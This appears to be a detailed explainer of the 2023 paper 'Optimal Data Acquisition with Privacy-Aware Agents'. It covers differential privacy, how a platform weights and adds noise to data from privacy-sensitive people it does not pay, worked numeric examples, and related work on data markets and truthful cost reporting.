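# "Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents" (Cummings, Elzayn, Gkatzelis, Pountourakis and Ziani, 2023)

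## The problem of collecting data from people who value privacy

*Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents* is a theory paper about how an organisation should collect sensitive data from people when it repays them with a useful result instead of money. Rachel Cummings (Columbia), Hadi Elzayn (Stanford), Vasilis Gkatzelis and Emmanouil Pountourakis (Drexel), and Juba Ziani (Georgia Tech) published it in the proceedings of the 2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. The paper belongs to mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science that studies rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result.

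Two cases motivate *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents*. The first is a video platform such as YouTube, which trains its recommendation system on what its users watch. In *How Differential Privacy Impacts Data Elicitation*, a December 2022 letter about the paper, Ziani points out that users who opt out of tracking can still watch the videos but lose personal recommendations. The second is a medical study of a rare disease. A patient may join in the hope of a new treatment but must hand over medical records, and anyone who learns that the patient took part also learns the diagnosis.

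The benefit in both cases grows with the number of people who join. An organisation (the "platform") can make joining safer by adding random noise to its results. More noise strengthens privacy but makes the results less accurate. Much research on private data analysis considers only this trade-off because it takes the data set as fixed. Cummings et al. argue that stronger protection may also bring in people who would otherwise stay out, and that their data may improve the results by more than the noise harms them. The platform then has to decide how much noise to add and how much weight to give each person's data.

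### Differential privacy

Removing names from a data set gives weak protection. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in anonymised data because only one record matched his demographic details. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of a computation's outputs.

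Cummings and colleagues state the guarantee separately for each person. Take two data sets, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in person $i$'s data. A randomised computation $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private with respect to person $i$ if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in O].$$

The privacy level is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the output does not depend on the person's data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the data can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10%, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ by at most about 65%. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the data can multiply that probability by up to about 20, which is a weak guarantee.

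The bound also covers whatever anyone later does with the output. As *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) explains, the use of a person's data can raise their chance of getting unwanted phone calls at dinner, or of being refused health insurance, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Strictly, though, the definition concerns two possible values of a participant's data, so it does not cover the rare-disease patient's other worry, that someone will learn the patient took part.

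The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to get the guarantee for a numerical answer. The platform computes the true answer and adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked at zero. With noise parameter $\eta$, the noise has density $\frac{\eta}{2}e^{-\eta|z|}$ at $z$ and variance $2/\eta^2$, so a larger $\eta$ means less noise.

How much privacy a given $\eta$ buys depends on the sensitivity of the answer, meaning the largest change that person $i$'s data alone could make to it. Call this $\Delta_i$. If the true answer is $q$ on one data set and $q'$ on the other, the densities of any published number $y$ under the two differ by a factor of

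$$\frac{e^{-\eta|y-q|}}{e^{-\eta|y-q'|}} \le e^{\eta|q-q'|} \le e^{\eta\Delta_i},$$

where the first step is the triangle inequality. The mechanism therefore gives person $i$ a privacy level of $\varepsilon_i = \eta\Delta_i$.

### The model

There are $n$ people, and person $i$ holds one number, $d_i$. The numbers are independent draws from a single distribution with an unknown mean $\mu$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The platform wants to estimate $\mu$, a simple task that stands in for training a model. It publishes

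$$\hat\mu = \sum_i w_i d_i + Z,$$

where $Z$ is the Laplace noise and the weight $w_i$ is the share of the estimate that comes from person $i$'s data. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. Since the noise averages zero, the estimate is then right on average, and its expected squared error equals its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2 + \frac{2}{\eta^2}.$$

The first term is the sampling error, which equals $\sigma^2/n$ when everyone has the same weight and is larger otherwise. The second term is the error added by the noise.

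The weights also settle how much privacy each person gets. If the data lie between 0 and 1, changing person $i$'s number can move the weighted sum by at most $w_i$, so the sensitivity is $w_i$ and

$$\varepsilon_i = w_i\,\eta.$$

A smaller weight gives a person more privacy because their data changes the estimate less, so the same noise hides the change better. A platform that adds noise only once can therefore give different people different guarantees. Cummings and colleagues write the sensitivity as $w_i$, which is correct only for data scaled to a range of length 1, a condition they don't state. For ages recorded from 0 to 100, the same $\eta$ would give everyone an $\varepsilon$ a hundred times larger, and for data with no upper bound the mechanism would give no privacy guarantee.

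Because the weights sum to 1, the participants' privacy levels sum to $\eta$. In effect, the platform chooses a total privacy loss, $\eta$, and divides it among the participants through the weights.

Suppose 100 people each hold a 0 or a 1, with $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, and the platform uses equal weights and $\eta = 50$. Each weight is 0.01, so each person gets $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The sampling term is $0.25/100 = 0.0025$ and the noise term is $2/2500 = 0.0008$, so the variance is 0.0033 and the typical error is about 0.06. The table shows what happens if the platform halves everyone's $\varepsilon$, depending on how many people the stronger privacy guarantee attracts.

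| People | ε for each | η | Sampling term | Noise term | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.0025 | 0.0032 | 0.0057 |
| 144 | 0.25 | 36 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0033 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.0021 |

If nobody new joins, the variance rises by more than 70%. With 44 extra people it returns to its original level, and with 100 extra the platform has a much better estimate and everyone has twice the protection. New participants help this much because, at a fixed $\varepsilon$, the noise term is inversely proportional to the square of the total number of participants, while the sampling term is inversely proportional only to the number itself.

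Protecting one reluctant person increases the variance far less than protecting everybody. In the first row, if the platform halves one person's weight to 0.005 and spreads the difference over the other 99, that person's $\varepsilon$ drops to 0.25 and everyone else's rises from 0.5 to about 0.503. The variance barely changes, and unequal weights would increase it substantially only if many people needed them.

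The platform already knows how much each person cares about privacy. It announces the weights $w_i$ and the noise parameter $\eta$, each person then decides whether to join, and the platform computes the estimate from the data of those who joined. The platform sets each person's $\varepsilon$ through $w_i$ and $\eta$, so a person who finds it too high can only decline. In the model, everyone who joins reports their data truthfully.

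The weights must sum to 1 over the people who join, so the platform has to predict who will join. It chooses the weights, the noise and the set of participants together, under the participation constraint that joining must leave each participant at least as well off as staying out. Cummings et al. work this out separately for people who weigh lost privacy against accuracy and for people who refuse any $\varepsilon$ above a fixed limit.

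The platform collects the true data and adds noise only to the final result, so the privacy guarantee protects people against outsiders who see that result. In the video example, it would not help a user who opts out because of what YouTube itself might do with their viewing history.

### Putting a cost on ε

Cummings and colleagues assume that a person $i$ who joins loses $c_i\varepsilon_i$, where the privacy cost $c_i$ is that person's loss per unit of $\varepsilon$. They take this linear form from Ghosh and Roth, who derive it from the differential privacy guarantee. Let $U$ be the person's expected well-being if the computation ignores their data. Differential privacy limits the change in the probability of every future event to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so using the data can change that expected well-being by at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)U$. For small $\varepsilon$ this bound is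 roughly $\varepsilon U$, so $U$ corresponds to $c_i$. The approximation becomes inaccurate fairly soon as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it understates the exact bound of about $0.65U$ by almost a quarter.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011) raise a different objection in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*. The level $\varepsilon$ describes the worst output a computation could produce, which may be very unlikely, so the typical loss can be much smaller. They would treat cost times $\varepsilon$, here $c_i\varepsilon_i$, only as an upper bound on the harm. If they are right, a platform that plans around $c_i\varepsilon_i$ will tend to give people more protection than it needs to persuade them to take part.

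### Earlier work on buying private data

Most earlier researchers assumed that the analyst pays people for their data. Ghosh and Roth started this line of work by treating differential privacy as a commodity. In their model, each person has one private bit, such as whether they have an embarrassing medical condition. A hospital already holds the bit, so people can't lie about it, but they can lie about how much they mind its use. An analyst who wants to count how many bits are 1 must pay each person enough to compensate for the privacy loss.

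Ghosh and Roth proved that an accurate estimate requires a minimum amount of privacy loss under any payment scheme. To get within $\alpha n/4$ of the true count with probability at least 2/3, the analyst must impose an $\varepsilon$ of at least $1/(\alpha n)$ on at least $(1-\alpha)n$ people. With 1,000 people and $\alpha = 0.1$, an error below 25 means that at least 900 people must each accept an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 or more. Drawing a small random sample does not avoid this requirement, since everyone who might be sampled bears some privacy loss. They also showed that, up to constant factors, the analyst needs only two levels of privacy loss, with one common $\varepsilon$ for everyone whose data the analyst buys and zero for the rest.

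A harder problem for any buyer is that people with something to hide may charge more for their data, in which case the cheapest sellers are not a fair sample. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem. Its analyst has a fixed budget and posts a menu of prices, each with a probability that the sale goes through. In its example, a health agency wants to estimate the average weight of a population. Half the people would step on a scale for nothing, a quarter want at least 4 dollars and a quarter want at least 8, and the agency can spend an average of 7 dollars per person. The best menu offers a certain sale at 7.20 dollars or a four-in-five chance of a sale at 8. The most reluctant quarter takes the second offer, and the agency multiplies their recorded weights by 5/4 to make up for those whose sales did not go through.

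Cummings and colleagues count data less when it comes from people who are more reluctant to share it. This avoids bias only because their model assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution, whatever their attitude to privacy. If the data were body weights, for example, and heavier people were more reluctant to share theirs, counting their data less would make the estimated average too low.

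Nissim and colleagues had studied polls and similar mechanisms in which people want a good outcome but dislike what it reveals about them. They designed the rules so that the harm from a false answer outweighs the privacy loss from a true one. This works for people whose concern for privacy is below some threshold. Those above it get a differential privacy guarantee but may not answer honestly. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) points out that participants have a reason to be truthful only if their answers can influence the outcome, and that same influence leaks information. The weight $w_i$ involves a similar tension, since data that improve the estimate also expose the person who supplied them.

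In a 2013 paper on databases with voluntary participation, Ghosh and Ligett let each person's privacy cost depend on who else joins. Cummings and colleagues describe the participants in that work as caring about how much privacy they get, not about what the buyer does with the data. *Individual Sensitivity Preprocessing for Data Privacy* (2018) suggests that an analyst in a market for privacy might do best by giving different people different guarantees, but leaves how to model such a market as an open question.

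Ziani writes that the authors know of no earlier model that combined these three features: people gain from the platform's result and receive no payment, the platform gives them personalised levels of differential privacy, and what each person gains depends on who else joins. The most similar work is a 2022 paper by Fallah, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, in which participants also benefit from accuracy but can lie about their privacy costs. Ziani describes it in the letter as a follow-up to an early version of the model, while the published paper describes it as concurrent work.

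## When people weigh privacy against accuracy

In the first of their two cases, Cummings and colleagues suppose that each person compares the benefit of the platform's estimate with the privacy they would lose by contributing to it. A person $i$ who joins gets the utility

$$u_i = f(V) - c_i w_i \eta,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the estimate and $f$ is a decreasing function, the same for everyone, that converts variance into benefit. They call this the "quasi-linear" model. A person who stays out gets a fixed utility $o$, the outside option, which might come from using their own data point as an estimate of the mean. The platform chooses the noise parameter, the weights and the set of participants $S$ to solve

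$$\min_{\eta,\,w,\,S}\ \sigma^2\sum_{i\in S} w_i^2+\frac{2}{\eta^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i w_i\eta \le f(V)-o\ \text{ for all } i\in S,$$

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The platform wants only a low variance. How well off people are matters to it only because they can stay out.

The platform does not need to choose $S$ (Claim 1 in the paper). A person whose data have zero weight loses no privacy, so the platform can include all $n$ people and give zero weight to the data of anyone it would have left out.

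A harder difficulty is that the problem is not convex. In a convex problem, the average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and an algorithm that keeps improving its answer cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. Here the privacy level is a product, $w_i\eta$, so averaging two acceptable solutions can produce an unacceptable one. A weight of 0.01 with $\eta = 20$ gives a person $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and so does a weight of 0.02 with $\eta = 10$. Their average, a weight of 0.015 with $\eta = 15$, gives $\varepsilon = 0.225$, which a person who accepts 0.2 might refuse.

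Fixing $\eta$ removes the difficulty, because each privacy cost is then proportional to a weight, the variance is a convex function of the weights, and the participation constraints are convex as long as $f$ is concave. The platform can efficiently find the best weights for any given $\eta$, so it only has to search over values of $\eta$.

Concavity means that each further reduction in variance is worth no more than the last. It therefore excludes people whose loss is proportional to the typical error, $\sqrt{V}$, because for them a given reduction in variance is worth more when the variance is small.

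### How the weights depend on privacy costs

For a fixed $\eta$, Cummings and colleagues find the best weights with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for an optimum under constraints. The test gives each constraint a multiplier, which measures how much the variance would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. Let $\lambda_i \ge 0$ be the multiplier on person $i$'s participation constraint and $\gamma$ the one on the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives, for any positive weight,

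$$w_i=\frac{\gamma-\lambda_i c_i\eta}{2\sigma^2\left(1-f'(V)\sum_j\lambda_j\right)}.$$

The denominator is the same for everyone, and it is positive because $f$ is decreasing. If person $i$ strictly prefers joining, the constraint is slack and $\lambda_i = 0$. Everyone in this position therefore has the same weight, $W$. If the constraint binds, then $c_i w_i\eta = f(V)-o$, so the weight is $K/c_i$ with $K = (f(V)-o)/\eta$. This is the paper's Theorem 1. Since no $\lambda_i$ is negative, a person whose constraint binds never has a weight above $W$, and the whole solution fits in one formula:

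$$w_i=\min\left(W,\ \frac{K}{c_i}\right).$$

People with a privacy cost below $K/W$ form the pooled group. Above that point, doubling the privacy cost halves the weight.

The KKT conditions require that some choice of weights leaves every constraint slack. A more direct argument needs neither this condition nor concavity. Suppose two people strictly prefer joining but have unequal weights. If the platform moves a small enough amount of weight from the larger to the smaller, the variance falls and everyone's benefit rises. The person whose weight rises loses slightly more privacy but still prefers to join. The original weights were therefore not optimal.

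The paper proves two more claims by shifting weight in the same way. As the privacy cost $c_i$ increases, weights never rise (Claim 2) and the total loss, $c_i w_i\eta$, never falls (Claim 3). People who care more about privacy therefore get an equal or smaller $\varepsilon$ but still bear an equal or larger loss.

Everyone also gets a positive weight, however much they value privacy. A person with zero weight would benefit from the estimate and lose no privacy, so the platform could give them a small weight without making them leave. Spreading the weight more evenly would reduce the variance.

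The gains from joining are much less evenly spread. A member of the pooled group gains $\eta(K-c_iW)$ by joining. Everyone outside the group is exactly as well off as if they had stayed out, because the platform uses their data up to the point where they would leave. At the best $\eta$, at least one person must be indifferent between joining and staying out, because if everybody strictly preferred joining, the platform could reduce the noise a little without losing anyone.

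An example that is not in the paper shows the sizes involved. Let $\sigma^2 = 1/4$ and $f(V) = -40V$, and let the outside option be one's own data point, so $o = -10$. There are 1,000 people with a privacy cost of 50 and 1,000 with a cost of 100. At the best $\eta$, which is about 280, the first group is pooled at $\varepsilon \approx 0.18$ and the second gets $\varepsilon \approx 0.10$. The first group would have accepted almost 0.20, but using their data that heavily would make the weights too unequal. Each member of the first group gains about 1 unit of utility by joining, and members of the second gain nothing. The variance is about 0.00016. If the platform instead gave everyone the highest $\varepsilon$ that the second group accepts, the variance would be about 9% higher.

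To find the best $\eta$, the platform can try each possible size $t$ of the pooled group. With people numbered from the lowest privacy cost to the highest, the weights sum to 1 when

$$W=\frac1t\left(1-K\sum_{i>t}\frac1{c_i}\right),$$

and the binding constraints require

$$K\eta=f\left(\sigma^2tW^2+\sigma^2K^2\sum_{i>t}\frac1{c_i^2}+\frac2{\eta^2}\right)-o.$$

(Cummings and colleagues print this equation without the second $\sigma^2$.) For each $t$, the platform tries a grid of values for $\eta$, solves for $K$ and keeps the best result. If $f$ is linear, the equation is quadratic in $K$ and easy to solve. The authors describe the lowest variance as a poorly understood function of $\eta$ and don't guarantee that a grid search will find its minimum.

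### Why participation reinforces itself

Cummings and colleagues attribute full participation to two effects. Each additional participant makes the estimate more accurate, which makes joining more attractive. Each also makes the result depend less on any other participant's data, which lowers the others' privacy loss.

The same effects can keep a small group from forming at all. Theorem 1 assumes that at least one set of weights satisfies all the constraints, and in a small population there may be none. Keep the numbers of the example above, but let everyone have a privacy cost of 100. Equal weights are then best, and people join only if

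$$100\,\varepsilon\le 40\left(\frac14-\frac1{4n}-\frac{2}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The left side is the privacy loss and the right side is the gain in accuracy over using one's own data point. People lose too much privacy if $\varepsilon$ is large, and the noise makes the estimate too inaccurate if it is small. With fewer than 75 people, no value of $\varepsilon$ avoids both problems.

| People | Best ε | Variance for each person |
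|---|---|---|
| 74 | none | 0.25 (own data point) |
| 75 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| 150 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0998 | 0.00045 |

Adding a 75th person cuts the variance to a third. Doubling the group to 150 then cuts it by a factor of seven.

The table also qualifies the second effect. More participants lower each person's privacy loss if $\eta$ stays the same, but the platform has no reason to keep it the same. As the group grows, the estimate becomes more valuable, so people tolerate a larger $\varepsilon$ and the platform reduces the noise to match. Each person therefore has weaker privacy in the group of 1,000 than in the group of 75. Since everyone has the same privacy cost, everyone is also exactly as well off as if they had stayed out, and the only benefit of the larger group is a more accurate estimate.

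Even with 1,000 people, whether they join depends on what they expect the others to do. Someone who thinks that nobody else will join expects to get back their own data point with noise added, which is worse than the data point itself. If everyone thinks so, nobody joins. The optimisation assumes the better outcome, in which people do join. For that to happen, they must be able to predict the variance, so the platform has to tell them the other participants' weights or they have to solve the platform's problem themselves. Cummings and colleagues concede that the second option may be unrealistic.

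People in this model can choose whether to take part but not their own $\varepsilon$, and later work suggests that this restriction helps. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies groups whose members decide both whether to join and how much noise to add to their own data before sharing it. Members add too much noise, because each counts their own privacy loss and ignores the accuracy that everyone else loses. Large groups then either fail to form or produce poor estimates. If a central designer sets one noise level for everybody and members decide only whether to join, the group comes within a constant factor of the best achievable accuracy and total welfare. Bassily and colleagues conclude that most of the inefficiency comes from the freedom to choose $\varepsilon$, with little due to the freedom to stay out.

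### When joining itself has a cost

Everyone gets a positive weight only because the privacy loss shrinks to zero as the weight does. That condition fails in the rare-disease study because taking part is itself revealing, as Ziani points out, and a smaller weight doesn't reduce that loss.

Suppose each person who joins bears a fixed loss $b$ on top of the loss from $\varepsilon$. In the example with identical people, even a perfect estimate is worth only 10 units more than one's own data point. With $b = 5$, the smallest group that can form grows from 75 people to 211, and with $b = 10$ or more, no group of any size can form. If $b$ differs between people, those whose $b$ exceeds the benefit stay out however little the platform uses their data. The platform then has to choose whom to include, a decision that Claim 1 had removed from the problem.

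Another assumption in the model is that people who stay out get none of the benefit. This is reasonable for personal recommendations, which YouTube can withhold. It is less reasonable for a medical study, since a new treatment normally reaches patients who took no part in the research. In the group of 1,000, one person's data improve the estimate by an amount worth less than 0.0001 units to that person, while their privacy loss is about 10 units. They would therefore stay out if they could use the estimate without sharing their data.

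### When people can exaggerate their privacy costs

The platform needs to know each $c_i$, and people have a reason to overstate it. If one person in the group of 1,000 claims a privacy cost of 200 instead of 100, the platform halves their $\varepsilon$. This reduces their privacy loss by about 5 units, and the estimate is almost as good as before. If everyone does the same, the variance more than doubles, to about 0.0011, but each person is still about 5 units better off. In a group of 75 to 148 people, if everyone claims 200, the platform would conclude that no design can attract them, although one exists at their true costs.

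In *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) solve this problem with payments in money or services. Their platform does not know anyone's privacy cost, only the probability distribution from which each cost comes. People report their costs, and the platform then sets each person's $\varepsilon$ and payment to minimise the variance plus the total payments. People can lie about their costs but not about their data.

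Let $\varepsilon_i(z)$ be the privacy level that person $i$ can expect after reporting a cost of $z$. Fallah and colleagues prove that truth-telling is each person's best choice, and that nobody regrets joining, only if $\varepsilon_i(z)$ never rises with $z$ and the expected payment has a particular form. The cheapest such payment is

$$t_i(c_i)=\mathbb{E}[V]-\sigma^2+c_i\,\varepsilon_i(c_i)+\int_{c_i}^{\infty}\varepsilon_i(z)\,dz.$$

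The first two terms deduct what the person gains in accuracy compared with using their own data point. The third repays their privacy loss. The integral is a premium for honesty, and it is larger for people with low costs, who have the most room to exaggerate. Someone whose true cost is $c$ but who claims a higher cost $c'$ ends up worse off by

$$\int_{c}^{c'}\big(\varepsilon_i(z)-\varepsilon_i(c')\big)\,dz,$$

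which is never negative, because $\varepsilon_i$ does not rise with the reported cost. A similar calculation rules out understatement. The guarantee holds on average over other people's costs and assumes that the others report truthfully.

The premium makes data more expensive for the platform than the privacy loss alone would. Each unit of $\varepsilon_i$ costs it the "virtual cost" $\psi_i = c_i + F_i(c_i)/F_i'(c_i)$, where $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of person $i$'s cost. If costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, for instance, a person with a cost of 1.5 has a virtual cost of 2. Provided that virtual costs rise with true costs, as they do for uniform, exponential and normal distributions, the platform's problem becomes

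$$\min_{\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n\ge0}\ (n+1)\,\frac{2+\sigma^2\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\varepsilon_i\right)^2}+\sum_i\psi_i\varepsilon_i.$$

The fraction is the variance. It is multiplied by $n+1$ because the platform wants accuracy for itself and can also deduct what each of the $n$ participants gains from accuracy from their payment. The problem is not convex, but Fallah and colleagues give an algorithm that solves it exactly in time proportional to $n\log n$, which is fast enough for very large groups.

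Its solution differs from Theorem 1 in who contributes. People with a virtual cost above some threshold get zero weight, and below the threshold $\varepsilon_i$ falls steadily as the virtual cost rises, with no pooled group. The platform that pays nothing can use a little of a very reluctant person's data, because the person's gain in accuracy makes up for the loss of privacy. The platform that pays must buy every unit of $\varepsilon$, and it does better buying from people who charge less. In a two-person example in the paper, it takes all its data from one person when their costs are far apart.

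Cummings and colleagues assume that the published estimate is a weighted average plus Laplace noise. Fallah and colleagues also prove a result that supports this choice. For any given privacy levels of at most 1, the best estimator of this kind has a worst-case error within a logarithmic factor of the lowest any method could achieve.

Payments change the setting, because the original question was how to collect data without them. Fallah and colleagues find that when people would benefit from the estimate even if they stayed out, the optimal privacy levels remain the same but the payments must rise, which is not an option for a platform with no money to pay people. Their method also requires the privacy cost to be the only thing about a person that the platform doesn't know. If the platform also didn't know how much each person valued accuracy, the payment formula would no longer be enough.

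## When people set a fixed privacy limit

In their other case, Cummings and colleagues consider people who refuse any $\varepsilon$ above a fixed limit and otherwise care only about accuracy. They call this the "privacy-constrained" model. Each person has a budget $B_i$, the largest privacy loss they will bear, and gets the utility

$$u_i=\begin{cases} g(V) & \text{if } c_i\varepsilon_i\le B_i,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

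where $g$ is a decreasing function of the variance and is never negative. A person therefore joins if $\varepsilon_i$ is at most their privacy limit, $\tau_i = B_i/c_i$. The platform solves

$$\min_{\eta,\,w}\ \sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2+\frac{2}{\eta^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i\eta\le\tau_i\ \text{ for all } i,$$

again with non-negative weights that sum to 1. As in the first case, it doesn't need to choose the set of participants separately (Claim 4).

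Participants have much less to work out in this model, because they only compare their own $\varepsilon$ with their limit and no longer have to predict the variance. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people can read their weight as a promised upper limit on how much the platform will use their data. The platform also needs less information, since one number per person replaces the privacy cost, the benefit function and the outside option.

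This simplicity depends on assuming that any estimate is worth having. For example, if ten people have a limit of 0.1 and $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, the best estimate the platform can offer them has a variance of about 2, eight times that of a single data point, yet in the model all ten join. Unlike in the first case, a group of any size can form, even if its estimate is useless.

### A common cap on ε

Number the people from the highest limit to the lowest. For any $\eta$ that the limits allow, Theorem 2 in the paper gives the best weights as

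$$w_i=W\ \text{ for } i\le t,\qquad w_i=\frac{\tau_i}{\eta}\ \text{ for } i>t,$$

for some number $t$. The first $t$ people are the pooled group, and everyone else is at their limit. The proof uses the KKT conditions in the same way as Theorem 1. Since the weights sum to 1, the common weight must be

$$W=\frac1t\left(1-\frac1\eta\sum_{i>t}\tau_i\right),$$

which is Corollary 2. As in the first case, everyone has a positive weight, and weights never rise as people get stricter (Claim 5). The same claim shows that $w_i/\tau_i$ never falls, so the platform uses at least as large a share of what stricter people allow.

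These formulas leave $t$ and $\eta$ open. Both follow if the platform chooses the privacy levels directly. Because $\varepsilon_i = w_i\eta$ and the levels sum to $\eta$, the variance is

$$V=\frac{\sigma^2\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2+2}{\left(\sum_i\varepsilon_i\right)^2},$$

and the only remaining constraint is that each $\varepsilon_i$ lies between 0 and $\tau_i$. The derivative with respect to one person's level is

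$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\varepsilon_i}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\left(\sum_j\varepsilon_j\right)^3}\left(\varepsilon_i\sum_j\varepsilon_j-\sum_j\varepsilon_j^2-\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A larger $\varepsilon_i$ has two effects. It lets the platform add less noise, and it makes the estimate depend more heavily on one person's data. The derivative is negative, so the first effect wins, as long as $\varepsilon_i$ is below

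$$E=\frac{\sum_j\varepsilon_j^2+2/\sigma^2}{\sum_j\varepsilon_j}.$$

This threshold is the same for everyone. In the best solution, each person therefore gets the smaller of their limit and the cap:

$$\varepsilon_i=\min(\tau_i,\,E).$$

If $t$ people are at the cap, they add $tE^2$ to both sides of the equation $E\sum_j\varepsilon_j=\sum_j\varepsilon_j^2+2/\sigma^2$. These terms cancel, which leaves

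$$E=\frac{\sum_{i>t}\tau_i^2+2/\sigma^2}{\sum_{i>t}\tau_i}.$$

The cap depends only on the people at their limits, not on how many people are in the pooled group or how far their limits exceed $E$.

A zero derivative could mark a merely local optimum, and Cummings and colleagues describe the problem as non-convex. It becomes convex if the platform works with the noise scale $s = 1/\eta$, because the constraint $w_i\le\tau_i s$ is then linear and the variance, $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2+2s^2$, is convex. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade studied the same problem at about the same time in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* (2023). They use this form (their $\eta$ is the noise scale) and point out that any modern convex solver can handle it.

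### An example with two groups

Suppose that $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, that 50 people accept an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.1, and that another 50 accept up to 10. This is a plausible rough picture of social media users. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2023) cites research that found one group of users who are very sensitive about privacy and another who don't care.

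The 50 people in the strict group are each at their limit of 0.1, so their limits sum to 5 and the squares of their limits sum to 0.5. The cap is $E = (0.5+8)/5 = 1.7$, and $\eta = 50\times0.1+50\times1.7 = 90$. Each strict person has a weight of about 0.0011, and each relaxed person has a weight of about 0.0189. In the table, the strict group stays at 0.1 while the relaxed group's $\varepsilon$ varies.

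| ε for the relaxed group | η | Sampling term | Noise term | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00250 | 0.02000 | 0.02250 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.00361 | 0.00222 | 0.00583 |
| 1 | 55 | 0.00417 | 0.00066 | 0.00483 |
| 1.7 | 90 | 0.00448 | 0.00025 | 0.00472 |
| 10 | 505 | 0.00490 | 0.00001 | 0.00491 |

If everyone gets $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise makes the variance almost five times as high as it needs to be. If the relaxed group gets its full $\varepsilon = 10$, hardly any noise remains, but the strict group's data make up only 1% of the estimate, and the sampling error rises by more than the noise falls. Leaving out the strict group and using $\varepsilon = 10$ for everyone else gives a variance of 0.00501.

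The relaxed group ends up with far more privacy than it requires. Its limit of $\varepsilon = 10$ means one person's data could multiply the probability of an output by about 22,000, but at the 1.7 it receives, the factor is at most 5.5. Chaudhuri and Courtade call this privacy "free" because the platform would gain nothing by using the relaxed group's data more heavily, even if those people had no objection to publishing it. Accuracy improves by only about 4% compared with using everyone's data as heavily as their limits allow.

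How much free privacy people get depends on how many others are strict. If $m$ people share a limit of $\tau$ and everyone else is at the cap, the formula reduces to

$$E=\tau+\frac{2}{\sigma^2m\tau}.$$

The cap falls from 1.7 to 0.18 when the number of strict people rises from 50 to 1,000. The small privacy losses of 1,000 people are together enough to keep the noise low, so the platform gains more from evening out the weights. Stricter limits raise the cap. If the 50 strict people accepted a privacy loss of only 0.05, the cap would rise to 3.25, and the relaxed group would get much weaker privacy.

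### Using the cap when people weigh privacy against accuracy

Cummings and colleagues note that $\tau_i$ plays the same role here as $1/c_i$ does in the first case. The connection is closer than a resemblance. A person who weighs privacy against accuracy also has a limit,

$$\tau_i=\frac{f(V)-o}{c_i},$$

which depends on the variance that the platform achieves. Fix these limits at their values in the best solution to the first case. No design that respects them can have a lower variance, because people would accept that design too, and it would then have been the best solution. The cap formula therefore holds in both cases.

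The platform can therefore solve the first case without a grid search over $\eta$. It starts with the limits people would have if the estimate were perfect, finds the lowest variance those limits allow, recalculates the limits from that variance, and repeats. The variance rises and the limits tighten in each round, until either both settle at the best solution or the limits reach zero and no group can form. The method doesn't require $f$ to be concave.

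In the earlier example with two groups of 1,000 people, the starting limits are 0.2 and 0.1. The first round gives a cap of $(10+8)/100 = 0.18$, which is very close to the solution. Convergence is slower when the group is barely large enough to form.

### Searching for the best η

The method in the paper is to try every possible size $t$ of the pooled group. For each $t$, Corollary 2 turns the variance into a function of $\eta$ alone. Claim 7 shows that this function falls and then rises, with its minimum at

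$$\eta^*=\frac{T^2+t\sum_{i>t}\tau_i^2+2t/\sigma^2}{T},\qquad T=\sum_{i>t}\tau_i.$$

This equals $T+tE$, the sum of everyone's privacy levels under the cap rule, so the two derivations agree. If $\eta^*$ lies outside the range that the limits allow, the best value is at one end of that range. When $t=n$, the sum $T$ has no terms and the formula no longer applies. Everyone then has the same weight, and the best choice is the largest $\eta$ that the strictest person accepts, $n\tau_n$.

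Claim 6, which gives the allowed range, contains a misprint. The pooled weight $W$ cannot be negative, so $\eta$ must be at least $T$. The pooled group's privacy level, $W\eta$, cannot exceed $\tau_t$, so $\eta$ must be at most $t\tau_t+T$. The correct range is therefore

$$\left[\,T,\ t\tau_t+T\,\right].$$

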